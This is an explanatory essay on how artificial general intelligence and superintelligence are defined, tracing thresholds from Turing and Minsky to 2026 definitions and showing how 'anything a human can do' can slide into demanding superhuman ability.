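# Defining artificial general intelligence without requiring superintelligence

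## What do artificial general intelligence and superintelligence mean?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is machine intelligence that can handle many kinds of tasks. Most people who use the term measure it against human ability, but they disagree about how much of that ability a machine has to match. Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Many of the largest AI companies are trying to build AGI, and some governments mention it in their policies, but they do not all accept the same definition.

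### Narrow and general

A calculator multiplies large numbers faster than any person, but it can do nothing outside arithmetic. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) observes that even the cleverest chess program could not find its way to city hall. Researchers call systems like Deep Blue narrow AI because they do one task, or a fixed set of tasks, and the skill does not carry over to anything else.

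Whether a calculator counts as AI is a matter of taste. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2023) classifies calculator software as "No AI" and Deep Blue as narrow AI, even though it rates Deep Blue's play at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. Both machines are narrow because they can do only a small range of tasks, and no amount of extra skill at chess would make Deep Blue general.

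The word "general" distinguishes AGI from AI built for narrow tasks. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains that the term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among researchers who thought their field had put too much effort into single tasks such as games and lost sight of broadly capable, humanlike machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone whose research had a more limited aim.

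A long list of skills is not quite enough for generality. In the 2013 essay *What is AGI?*, Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute imagines engineers combining the best narrow programs into one "Kludge AI" that would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. Muehlhauser concedes that particular people have a similar mix of abilities. But a person can apply what they learned elsewhere to an unfamiliar problem, which the Kludge AI would not necessarily be able to do. Morris and colleagues likewise treat the ability to learn new tasks as a prerequisite for generality.

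### Superintelligence

The idea of a machine far beyond human ability is older than the term AGI. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than itself. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

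The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the word "superintelligence" for much the same idea. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in almost every area, and counts wisdom and social skills as well as creativity in science. Bostrom's better-known definition, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, covers any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every domain that matters. The later definition refers only to "humans" rather than the best human brains, but both require a large margin across almost every field, so a chess computer does not qualify however well it plays. The 1998 paper also excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and they do worse than one person at many things. The scientific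 community, for example, cannot hold a real-time conversation.

In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) set a higher bar for ASI, reserving the term for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. Their example of such a group is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They define AGI as a system that roughly matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They add that the first AGI will be superhuman at many things, because current models already are. Since both AGI and ASI will have some superhuman strengths, the difference between them under these definitions is how well the system does on its weaker tasks.

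### Four choices in every definition

Generality comes in degrees. Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider an intelligence more general the wider the range of goals it can achieve and of environments it can achieve them in, and they see no sharp break between narrow and general. Anyone who wants a yes-or-no answer about whether a system is general therefore has to set a threshold, which means choosing the comparison class, the coverage, the aggregation rule and the reliability, whether or not they state those choices.

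The term "human-level" does not by itself specify a comparison class, meaning the group of humans a machine is compared with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that people differ so much in culture, development, education and access to tools that the term has no well-defined reference point, and so cannot serve as a theoretical definition. That seems right about the term on its own, but researchers can fix much of the problem by specifying a population. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use a "well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues compare the machine with adults who have the skill in question, so a test of English writing involves only people who are literate and fluent in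 English.

The Legg–Hutter score measures intelligence without reference to people. It is an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Genewein and colleagues use it for theoretical grounding, but it is a continuous scale with no threshold for AGI, so they return to the median human to say roughly where AGI falls.

Coverage is the range of tasks or abilities that count. OpenAI's charter counts economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues count cognitive tasks and do not require physical ones, so a system that cannot fold laundry could still be AGI. Two lists of ten mental abilities differ on speed. Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the total, while Burnell and colleagues keep it outside their ten faculties, partly because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking.

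Turning many test scores into one verdict requires an aggregation rule. Hendrycks and colleagues add up ten equally weighted scores and count only a total of 100% as AGI. Morris and colleagues require 50th-percentile performance on *most* cognitive tasks, which allows some failures. Burnell and colleagues prefer to report a profile across all ten faculties, and they warn that a system with a significant weakness in even one will probably be unable to do some real-world tasks that most people can do. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any single overall number is arbitrary, because a different but equally justified weighting of the tasks could give a very different result. Their objection is strongest against averages. If a system must pass every test, the weights don't matter, although someone still has to choose the tests.

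Reliability is how consistently the system has to succeed. The definition by cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, which Morris and colleagues discuss, requires reliability comparable to or beyond that of human intelligence. Morris and colleagues likewise hold that a language model that can write code or do mathematics but is "not reliably correct" does not yet perform well enough. Burnell and colleagues note that the same system can produce wildly different results when it repeats a task, especially a complex task with several steps. If a definition doesn't specify how reliable the system must be, a tester can count one good run as a success.

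### A worked example

Suppose a system ranks at the 90th percentile of typical adults for writing, the 99th for calculation, and zero for remembering what happened the day before. Suppose also that a definition of AGI covers these three abilities, compares the system with typical adults, scores one attempt per task, and requires an average percentile of at least 50. The system averages 63, so it qualifies. Each of the other rows below changes one of these choices and keeps the rest.

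| What changes | Writing | Calculation | Memory | Result | AGI? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (starting definition) | 90 | 99 | 0 | Average 63 | Yes |
| Comparison class: professional writers and accountants | 40 | 70 | 0 | Average 37 | No |
| Coverage: memory counts as three separate abilities | 90 | 99 | 0, 0, 0 | Average 38 | No |
| Aggregation rule: the lowest score decides | 90 | 99 | 0 | Lowest 0 | No |
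| Reliability: ten sound reports in a row | 20 | 99 | 0 | Average 40 | No |

The writing score drops to 20 in the reliability row because a system that usually writes good reports may still fail to produce many in a row. This score, like the others in the table, is invented. Suppose that one in ten of the system's otherwise excellent reports contains an invented fact. A tester who reads one report will usually see good work, but the chance of ten sound reports in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35%, if the errors are independent. A careful person who slips once in a hundred reports would manage the same run about 90% of the time.

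With different numbers, some of these verdicts would not flip. The choices also interact. The system fails the lowest-score rule only because of memory. If memory were removed from the list, the lowest score would be 90, and the system would easily pass the strictest rule in the table. Someone could call any of these definitions "human-level" without being obviously dishonest.

The example is plausible. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a model OpenAI released in 2025, full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

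### Uneven abilities

A common name for this pattern is "jagged intelligence". Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, describes an uneven boundary between what AI can and cannot do, with powerful abilities next to basic blunders. An older observation, Moravec's paradox from 1988, is that things people find easy are hard for machines, while things people find hard are often easier for them. Today's language models also have gaps within purely mental work. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, from November 2026, is one of the two models at the top of the research group Epoch AI's capabilities index. Yet when Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work, none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But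 Its Head Gets Dumb*, describes a model that solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's judgment, but such a weakness would matter more in office work than on a benchmark.

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists call the statistical factor that reflects this the general factor, or *g*. Many take *g* to be a real, measurable feature of the mind, while critics such as the cognitive scientist Gary Lupyan think IQ scores reflect current cultural values and conditions. The evidence comes from humans and may not apply to AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that language models can already beat the human average on IQ tests, but that this does not establish human-level AGI, because the link between puzzle-solving and wider competence holds, at best, only among humans.

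To assess a machine's memory, a tester has to test it directly. Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is a guide to which abilities to test. It divides human cognition into broad abilities and many narrower ones, such as induction and associative memory. It draws on more than a century of factor analysis, a method for finding which test scores rise and fall together. Hendrycks and colleagues derived their ten abilities from CHC theory.

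### When "human-level" stops describing a human

All four choices can make the definition stricter. A writer can replace the typical adult with the best expert at each task, widen the coverage from most tasks to all of them, let the lowest score decide the result, and require near-perfect reliability. There is a sensible argument for each step. A definition that combines all four is still "human-level" in the sense that some human can do each task on the list, but no single human could meet it.

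The AI pioneer Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test", on which human-level AI must be able to do the jobs people do. In 2013, Muehlhauser suggested making the test precise with a vocational exam for each job on a long list. He called this "a bit 'unfair'" because he doubted that any single human could pass them all. He defended it on the grounds that many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all the exams if they could spend a lifetime training for each one, and that a fast-learning machine with near-perfect memory would in effect have that time. This is a reasonable prediction of what a general learner could achieve, but using the exams as a threshold excludes a machine that learns as well as a very capable person and no faster.

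According to Genewein and colleagues, a system that reached expert level across a broad set of tasks, without exceeding the experts in any of them, would "arguably also constitute a form of artificial superintelligence", somewhere between their AGI and their ASI. Other writers unintentionally blur the line between AGI and superintelligence. *AGI*, *superintelligence* and *ultraintelligence* are often used interchangeably in the literature, according to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025). The paper itself defines AGI as an AI that can do "any cognitive task a human can accomplish", which could mean everything one ordinary person can do or everything that anyone can do.

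A definition of AGI can include the words "human-level" and still set a threshold beyond what any human can do. Some writers think the ordinary use of "AGI" has already shifted to a threshold that high. Others think the standard has dropped, and that people now apply the term to systems that would not have qualified before.

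## Has the threshold for AGI risen over time?

Most definitions of AGI, or of something like it, appear in dated texts, so anyone can check whether the threshold has moved. It has neither risen nor fallen steadily. Some of the oldest definitions are among the most demanding, and the sharpest single rise was in the threshold for a different term.

### Before the term existed

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game played over typed messages. An interrogator questions a man and a woman and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's place, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. Turing did not set out to define general intelligence with this game.

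The interrogator can ask about nearly any field of human endeavour, but the standard within each field is low. In Turing's specimen dialogue, the respondent refuses to write a sonnet ("I never could write poetry") and, asked to add 34957 to 70764, pauses for half a minute and answers 105621 instead of 105721. A machine could evidently pass while being bad at poetry and arithmetic, as long as it was bad at them in the way a person might be.

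In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. These figures, the best known in the paper, were a forecast and not a pass mark.

Twenty years later, Life magazine profiled a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. In the article, *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) quotes Marvin Minsky of MIT predicting a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" within three to eight years. Minsky's examples were reading Shakespeare, greasing a car, playing office politics, telling a joke and having a fight. Other researchers thought the timetable optimistic, and "give us 15 years" was a common reply. The article is sensational and misnames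 Turing "Ronald", so its exact wording should be treated with some caution, but the order of the predicted stages is clear: the machine first matches an average person, then teaches itself and reaches "genius level" in a few months, and a few months after that its powers become incalculable. Minsky distinguished average human intelligence from genius and superintelligence, even though he expected the machine to pass from one to the next within a year or so.

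### Two beginnings for one term

The first known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a 1997 paper in which the physicist Mark Gubrud argued that self-replicating factories and automated weapons production could set off an arms race. Morris and colleagues quote his definition, which covers systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", reason with general knowledge, and can serve in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations that would otherwise need a human intelligence. Such operations need engineers and commanders, so a system that only matched a typical adult would not meet this definition.

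However, Gubrud may have been defining only advanced AGI, leaving ordinary AGI undefined. *Evolving definitions of powerful AI*, an online timeline of dated quotations, has a longer version of Gubrud's sentence that begins "By advanced artificial general intelligence, I mean".

AI researchers did not notice the paper, and they got the term from a book title instead. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?* (2011), Goertzel recalls editing a collection with Cassio Pennachin in about 2002 on AI "with broad capabilities at the human level and beyond". Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The editors seem to have kept both names for a while, since *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) lists the forthcoming book as *Real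 AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*.

The editors' own definition of AGI in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2005) was loose. AGI systems have "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts, and can learn to solve problems they did not know about when they were created. The definition does not compare these systems with humans or anything else, and "a variety" could mean almost any coverage. In the preface, the editors conceded that general intelligence is "not a fully well-defined term", although they thought it had a clear qualitative meaning. *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the opening chapter by Pennachin and Goertzel, contrasts AGI with narrow AI, a distinction that did not require knowing exactly where the human level was.

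In 2005, Nils Nilsson, one of the leaders of the robot project Darrach had written about, proposed the employment test, which measures progress by the fraction of people's jobs that machines can do acceptably. No one person could pass the full test, but "acceptably" is a modest standard within each job, and the test doesn't specify the fraction at which human-level AI begins.

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, scored agents on their ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They chose an absolute measure over an IQ-style scale, which ranks an individual against a group, because some machines could be many orders of magnitude better than others and a relative ranking would keep changing as technology improved.

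### Surveys and companies

In 2014 Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed AI experts about the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", defined as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They avoided the term AGI, so that their questionnaire would not seem tied to a particular group, and the idea of a general human level. Two years later Katja Grace and colleagues used the same phrase in another expert survey, but required unaided machines to do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition had expanded from most professions to every task, and from matching a typical human to doing better work than human workers at lower cost. This is the steepest rise between any two definitions in the record, but both define high-level machine intelligence rather than AGI, and different researchers wrote them for different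 surveys.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI used the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at "most economically valuable work". From 2023, new definitions appeared in quick succession. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft wrote one for a paper on GPT-4, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in an essay that AGI had already arrived. OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, also offered new wordings. The table includes Gary Marcus's definition from 2022 and Legg's from 2023, which led to a public argument between them.

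| Year | Who | Compared with | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1950 | Turing | An ordinary person, as judged by an interrogator | Anything an interrogator can ask in typed text |
| 1970 | Minsky | An average human being | Everyday mental, social and physical tasks |
| 1997 | Gubrud | The human brain, and whoever would otherwise do the work | Essentially any phase of industrial or military operations |
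| About 2002 | Goertzel, Pennachin and Legg | Nobody | A variety of complex problems, including new ones |
| 2005 | Nilsson | An acceptable worker in each job | The jobs people ordinarily do |
| 2007 | Legg and Hutter | Nobody | A wide range of environments |
| 2014 | Müller and Bostrom (high-level machine intelligence) | A typical human | Most professions |
| 2016 | Grace and colleagues (high-level machine intelligence) | Human workers, whom the machine must beat | Every task |
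| 2018 | OpenAI's charter | Humans, whom the system must beat | Most economically valuable work |
| 2022 | Marcus | "Human intelligence", unspecified | Flexible and general, with five sample tasks |
| 2023 | OpenAI | Humans, whom the system must beat | "Generally" |
| 2023 | Bubeck and colleagues | "Human-level", unspecified | Broad abilities, including planning and learning from experience |
| 2023 | Legg | A typical human, whom the system must beat | Virtually all cognitive tasks people can typically do |
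| 2023 | Agüera y Arcas and Norvig | Nobody | A wide range of topics and tasks |
| 2023 | Morris and colleagues | The median adult with the relevant skill | Most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills |
| 2025 | Altman | "Human level", unspecified | Many fields |
| 2025 | Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult | Ten mental abilities, with full marks in all |
| 2026 | Genewein and colleagues | The median person | Most cognitive tasks |

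Definitions from 1970, 2014, 2023 and 2026 use the typical or median human as a benchmark, so that benchmark has been available throughout. Definitions that require beating people rather than matching them become more common from 2016. Gubrud's and Nilsson's early definitions already had the wider coverage. The apparent trend depends on which definitions are compared, with a rise from Minsky's to the one in OpenAI's charter and a fall from Gubrud's to Altman's.

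### The case that the threshold rose

The "AI effect" is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" to preserve humanity's distinction. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, a 2025 Scientific American article by Deni Ellis Béchard, gives examples. People treated chess as a proxy for thinking until Deep Blue beat Kasparov, and then it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the news got little attention.

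Turing had expected the opposite, that people would use the word "thinking" more loosely as machines improved. He also predicted that by the end of the century "general educated opinion" would have changed enough for people to speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. But by 2007, Legg and Hutter could point out that researchers had stopped treating memory and arithmetic tasks as meaningful tests of intelligence once computers could do them easily, though these tasks had once seemed to be hallmarks of human intelligence. They expected the concept to keep changing with the technology.

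Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, has remarked that researchers of seven years ago would have called today's models AGI. In a May 2026 episode of the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *Gemini Co-Lead on World Models, RL's Next Domains & Continual Learning*, he also said that AGI may in some meaningful sense already be here, even if the standard for it keeps changing.

Two definitions survive from around 2019, seven years before 2026. One is in OpenAI's charter, which was then a year old. The other is from François Chollet, then a critic of skill-based definitions, who in 2019 defined intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience. Neither definition depends on whether a system would have amazed people. Vinyals could still be right about how researchers would have reacted, but a reaction to a first demonstration is weak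 evidence about a threshold, because people find many of a system's weaknesses only after using it for a while. The researchers of 2019 would presumably have found them too.

The way people use the word is better evidence for a rise. Agüera y Arcas observes in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that many people who say "AGI" now mean what he would call ASI, or something about souls or consciousness. For example, *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article on the Marine Corps University website, introduces "Superintelligence, or artificial general intelligence (AGI)" as a single thing and defines it in almost the same words as Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* reported the same mixing of terms in the wider literature.

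So some people's threshold for AGI has risen, but it is unclear how common this is. One Google executive's impression and a few examples cannot show what most people mean by the term, or whether they meant something different ten years ago. A poll repeated over several years would be much better evidence than a collection of quotations. Turing thought it absurd to settle the meaning of "think" with a Gallup poll, but the claim here is about how people use a word.

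### Dropping a bad test

Distinguishing tests from definitions makes the AI effect look less like cheating. A definition of AGI states what a system must be able to do, and a test checks whether it can, usually from a small sample. If a machine passes a test without the ability it was supposed to detect, the test is flawed, and people can abandon it without changing the definition.

Chess fits this description well. Playing it well seemed a reasonable sign of general intelligence when the only good players were people, who could also hold a conversation and find their way home. Deep Blue showed that searching through enormous numbers of positions was enough to play superbly. None of the definitions in the table mentions chess, so none of them changed when chess stopped being seen as a sign of general intelligence after 1997.

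The Turing test is a harder case because Turing offered his game as a replacement for the question of whether machines can think, not merely as a sign of thinking. However, critics objected to the test before any machine had passed it. Morris and colleagues argue that it often shows how easy people are to fool, and the work they cite includes Joseph Weizenbaum's from 1966, the year he described the simple chatbot ELIZA, so the objection long predates today's language models. They also reject the test for their own purposes because language models already pass some versions of it, which is closer to what Hofstadter describes. The charge of raising the threshold would be stronger against a critic who had praised the Turing test until 2024 and dismissed it in 2025.

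The Scientific American article goes further, suggesting that once machines had won at chess and Go, a general system also had to solve doctoral-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make fortunes on the stock market. The tone is ironic, but some writers have set similar standards. In 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, described an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. In 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed that an AI should turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months. Neither called the result AGI. Amodei prefers "powerful AI" because he finds "AGI" imprecise and burdened with hype, and Suleyman's term is "artificial capable intelligence". Readers who treat these as descriptions of AGI have adopted a higher threshold, although no one has changed a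 definition of AGI.

### The case that the threshold fell

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that the threshold has fallen. They were responding to an essay in *Nature* by Eddy Keming Chen and colleagues, who had concluded that AI already has human-level intelligence. The three say that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that this understanding stayed broadly stable for years. As commercial incentives grew, they argue, some writers began to equate AGI with high benchmark scores and others with the ability to do a large share of paid work. They see no evidence that any system has met the original standards.

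Their history oversimplifies economic definitions. Gubrud's 1997 definition already refers to industrial operations, and Nilsson proposed the employment test in 2005, ten years before OpenAI existed. The economic standard is also demanding. Morris and colleagues match OpenAI's charter to their "Exceptional AGI" level, which requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. They place Legg's definition two levels lower, at the 50th percentile. On that scale, the charter raised the required performance even though it narrowed the range of tasks to paid work.

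The original standards are also less definite than the argument requires. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite Legg and Hutter's definition, but that is a continuous measure with no pass mark, so a system cannot meet or miss it. They also argue that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to sort photographs by whether they contain people, even photographs they have never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason flexibly outside the task. This is a fair warning against inferring broad ability from a few tests. But requiring particular inner processes for AGI would add a condition to Legg and Hutter's measure, which depends only on how well an agent achieves its goals.

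The claim has stronger support when it comes to learning. The 2005 book's editors required AGI systems to learn to solve new problems, and Nilsson wanted "general-purpose, educable systems" that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs. OpenAI's charter does not mention learning. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, Marcus points out that engineers could in principle replace jobs one by one, building a specialised system for each, until every job was replaced. That would transform the economy without producing anything general. The charter does not clearly rule this out, since it refers to "systems" in the plural.

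OpenAI's wording has also softened. Its 2018 charter required AGI to outperform people at most economically valuable work. In February 2023 OpenAI described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". By 2025 Altman, who called AGI "a weakly defined term", was describing a system that could tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". That description requires AGI only to match people, and in "many" fields rather than at "most" economically valuable work. This is the best documentary evidence of a lower threshold, because all three statements came from the same organisation. It is not conclusive, because Altman was briefly explaining the term in a blog post and the charter's definition was still the official one later that year.

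Marcus also counts the 2023 essay by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig as a premature declaration of victory. They held that the language models of the day were already AGI because they could discuss many topics and perform many kinds of task, including some that nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that level of intelligence is separate from generality, so the first large language models could be barely articulate and still general. Morris and colleagues reply that generality must come with adequate performance.

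The essay's standard is very low compared with Gubrud's definition or OpenAI's, but it resembles what the term meant to the people who popularised it. Their loose definition did not require a system to match a person either, so restoring the original meaning of AGI would mean accepting a standard without that requirement. Goertzel has also drawn the same distinction between the generality of an intelligence and its level. However, the definition in the 2005 book also included self-understanding, autonomous self-control and the ability to learn, and it is doubtful that the chatbots of 2023 had those to a "reasonable degree".

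### Legg and Marcus, 2023

In 2023 Legg and Marcus each suggested that other people were moving the goalposts. Both had taken a position before, so their dispute is a useful test of whether the threshold has risen.

Legg wrote on X that AGI meant doing better than a typical human on "virtually all cognitive tasks that humans can typically do", and that it was probably not far off. He said some people now wanted to set the bar so high that most humans would fail, which only showed how much progress there had been. Marcus replied that his own standard had not changed and that Legg had lowered the bar, which he compared to lowering a basketball rim from ten feet to seven.

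Marcus had two pieces of evidence. One was Marcus's definition from 2022, which calls for flexibility and generality along with "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence". According to Marcus, both Legg and Goertzel approved it at the time. The other was a bet that Marcus had offered to Elon Musk in 2022 on when AGI would arrive, with criteria drawn up together with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. There were five tasks:

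- understand a film
- understand a novel
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- write a 10,000-line program without bugs
- convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbolic form

Marcus says ordinary untrained people can do three of these but not the other two. The forecasting site Metaculus posted the criteria, the Long Now Foundation offered to host the bet, and Marcus remembers that the field found the criteria reasonable. He concludes that, before the excitement over language models, everyone assumed AGI meant more than beating ordinary people.

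The bet shows that Marcus did not raise his standard for AGI in response to progress. Legg was right that some people wanted a standard most humans would fail, since most humans cannot write 10,000 lines of faultless code. But Marcus, Gubrud and Nilsson had all published such standards before the progress that supposedly led people to raise them.

This does not mean that Legg had lowered the bar. Morris and colleagues, including Legg, say that Legg and Goertzel popularised AGI as a machine able to do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. The 2023 statement is slightly stricter than that wording because it requires better than typical performance. The attribution is retrospective, and Legg had an interest in the matter, so it cannot prove what he had in mind in 2001.

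Legg's statement leaves out reliability and resourcefulness, which were part of the definition he had approved in 2022. However, Marcus overstates the gap by paraphrasing Legg's standard as beating the average untrained person "on many tasks", when Legg had written "virtually all". Marcus also argues that people expect a machine to be right every time, as a calculator is, but this concerns what the standard should be rather than whether it had changed.

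The most likely explanation is that the two men had agreed on wording but not on a threshold. "Comparable to human intelligence" does not specify which human. Legg could take it to mean a typical person, while Marcus could have in mind someone who cooks, programs and formalises proofs. In 2022, no machine was close to either standard, so they had little reason to notice the difference.

### Clear only from a distance

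The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving compares talking about AGI to driving to the Bay Area. From the far side of the country, "the Bay Area" is a good enough name for the destination, and everyone in the car agrees on the route. Near the end of the drive they have to choose between San Francisco and San Jose, and they may find that they never had the same place in mind. The destination was vague from the start, which did not matter until they got close, so their disagreement does not mean that anyone has moved it.

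Much in the early texts supports this reading. The editors of the 2005 book admitted in the preface that their subject lacked a full definition. In 2011 Goertzel called the word "general" problematic because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others. Müller and Bostrom left the idea of a general human level out of their survey because they found it troublesome. Morris and colleagues likewise object that the definition they trace to Legg and Goertzel does not specify which tasks or which people count.

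Vagueness does not explain every difference between definitions. Grace and colleagues' definition is clearly stricter than Müller and Bostrom's, and Altman's 2025 wording is clearly weaker than the charter's. Minsky's standard of an average human being was not especially vague, and Legg and Hutter's measure is a mathematical formula. The usual meaning of a vague term can also change while the term stays the same, as it would if most people using one name for their destination had San Francisco in mind at first and later insisted on San Jose. People may also have motives for preferring one meaning. Musser suggests that the field used to redraw the boundary between machines and people to keep them apart, while the leading companies now try to collapse it.

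The comparison also assumes that the possible destinations are close together, as San Francisco and San Jose are for someone driving from New York. Minsky thought the same was true of machine intelligence, with only months between a machine as intelligent as an average human being and one at the level of a genius. If he was right, the choice of AGI definition makes little practical difference, because a system that meets the weakest definition will soon meet the strongest. But if the gap is ten years, two people who both forecast "AGI by 2030" could be making very different predictions.

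## How can "anything a human can do" come to mean superintelligence?

Two people who define AGI as a machine that can do "anything a human can do" may mean very different machines. One may mean a machine that can do everything a particular person can do, and the other a machine that can do every task that anyone in the world can do.

Suppose the only people in the world were a watchmaker, a mathematician and a poet, none of whom could do the others' work. A machine that could do everything the watchmaker can would satisfy the one-person reading, even if it couldn't prove a theorem or write a poem. The task-by-task reading requires the same machine to make watches, prove theorems and write poems, although nobody in this world can do all three. The two readings differ only in the order of "there is a person" and "for every task". In the real world, with about eight billion people, the task-by-task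 reading requires a machine to speak every language that anyone speaks and prove every theorem that anyone can prove.

### The best person at each task

Most writers who arrive at the task-by-task reading probably don't intend it. First they let the human change with the task, comparing the machine with a cook at cooking and a lawyer at law. Then they choose the best cook and the best lawyer, because anything the most skilled person can do is something a human can do. They end up comparing the machine with a composite human, an imaginary person with the best human ability at every task.

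Some published definitions of AGI require superhuman ability. *Superhuman?*, an article in the AI newsletter One Useful Thing, describes AGI as "a machine that beats humans at every possible task". Others require slightly less. The evaluation group METR has used the term for AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complicated projects lasting months. This allows some failures, but it still requires expertise in the vast majority of office jobs, which no single person has.

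A machine that only equalled the composite human would not be superintelligent under Bostrom's 1998 definition, because it would be no better than the best human brain in each field. It arguably would be under his looser 2014 definition, because it would outperform every actual person at nearly everything, usually by a wide margin.

The puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-2 illustrates the gap between a person and a composite. According to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a 2025 forum post, typical people average 60% on it, yet at least two people have solved each task within two attempts. So "humans can solve all of these puzzles" is true of people taken together, and a machine that had to solve them all would need to do far better than a typical person.

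### How many people are good at everything?

Requiring many abilities at once can rule out almost everyone. Half of all people are at or above the median on any one ability. If ten abilities were unrelated, so that a person's rank on one gave no clue to their rank on the others, the share of people at or above the median on all ten would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is higher. *Orthant probabilities and the attainment of maxima on a vertex* (Pinasco, Smucler and Zalduendo, 2020) gives a formula for scores that follow a bell curve and have the same correlation, ρ, between every pair. The share of people above the median on all *n* abilities is the average of Φ(Z√(ρ/(1−ρ)))^*n*, where Z is a random draw from the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the proportion of the curve below x. When ρ is 0.5, the square root equals 1, and Φ(Z) is equally likely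 to take any value between 0 and 1. The average of its *n*th power is then 1/(*n*+1), which is 1 in 11 for ten abilities.

A correlation of 0.5 for every pair is fairly generous. The subtests of a common adult intelligence test mostly correlate at between 0.3 and 0.6, and at 0.3 the formula gives about 1 in 27. Extending the same model to higher levels of ability gives these results:

| Level required on all ten abilities | Share of people if abilities are unrelated | Share if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
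| --- | --- | --- |
| Median or above | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| Top 1% | 1 in 10^20 | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Top one in a million | 1 in 10^60 | About 1 in 16 trillion |

If abilities are correlated, tens of thousands of living people would be in the top 1% on all ten, so such versatility is rare but does exist. At the one-in-a-million level, which is closer to what "top expert" suggests, nobody alive would qualify under the model, though the bell curve may be inaccurate that far from the average. But the table covers only ten aptitudes, while a definition based on jobs or tasks covers thousands of trained skills, and nobody lives long enough to become a top expert in more than a few.

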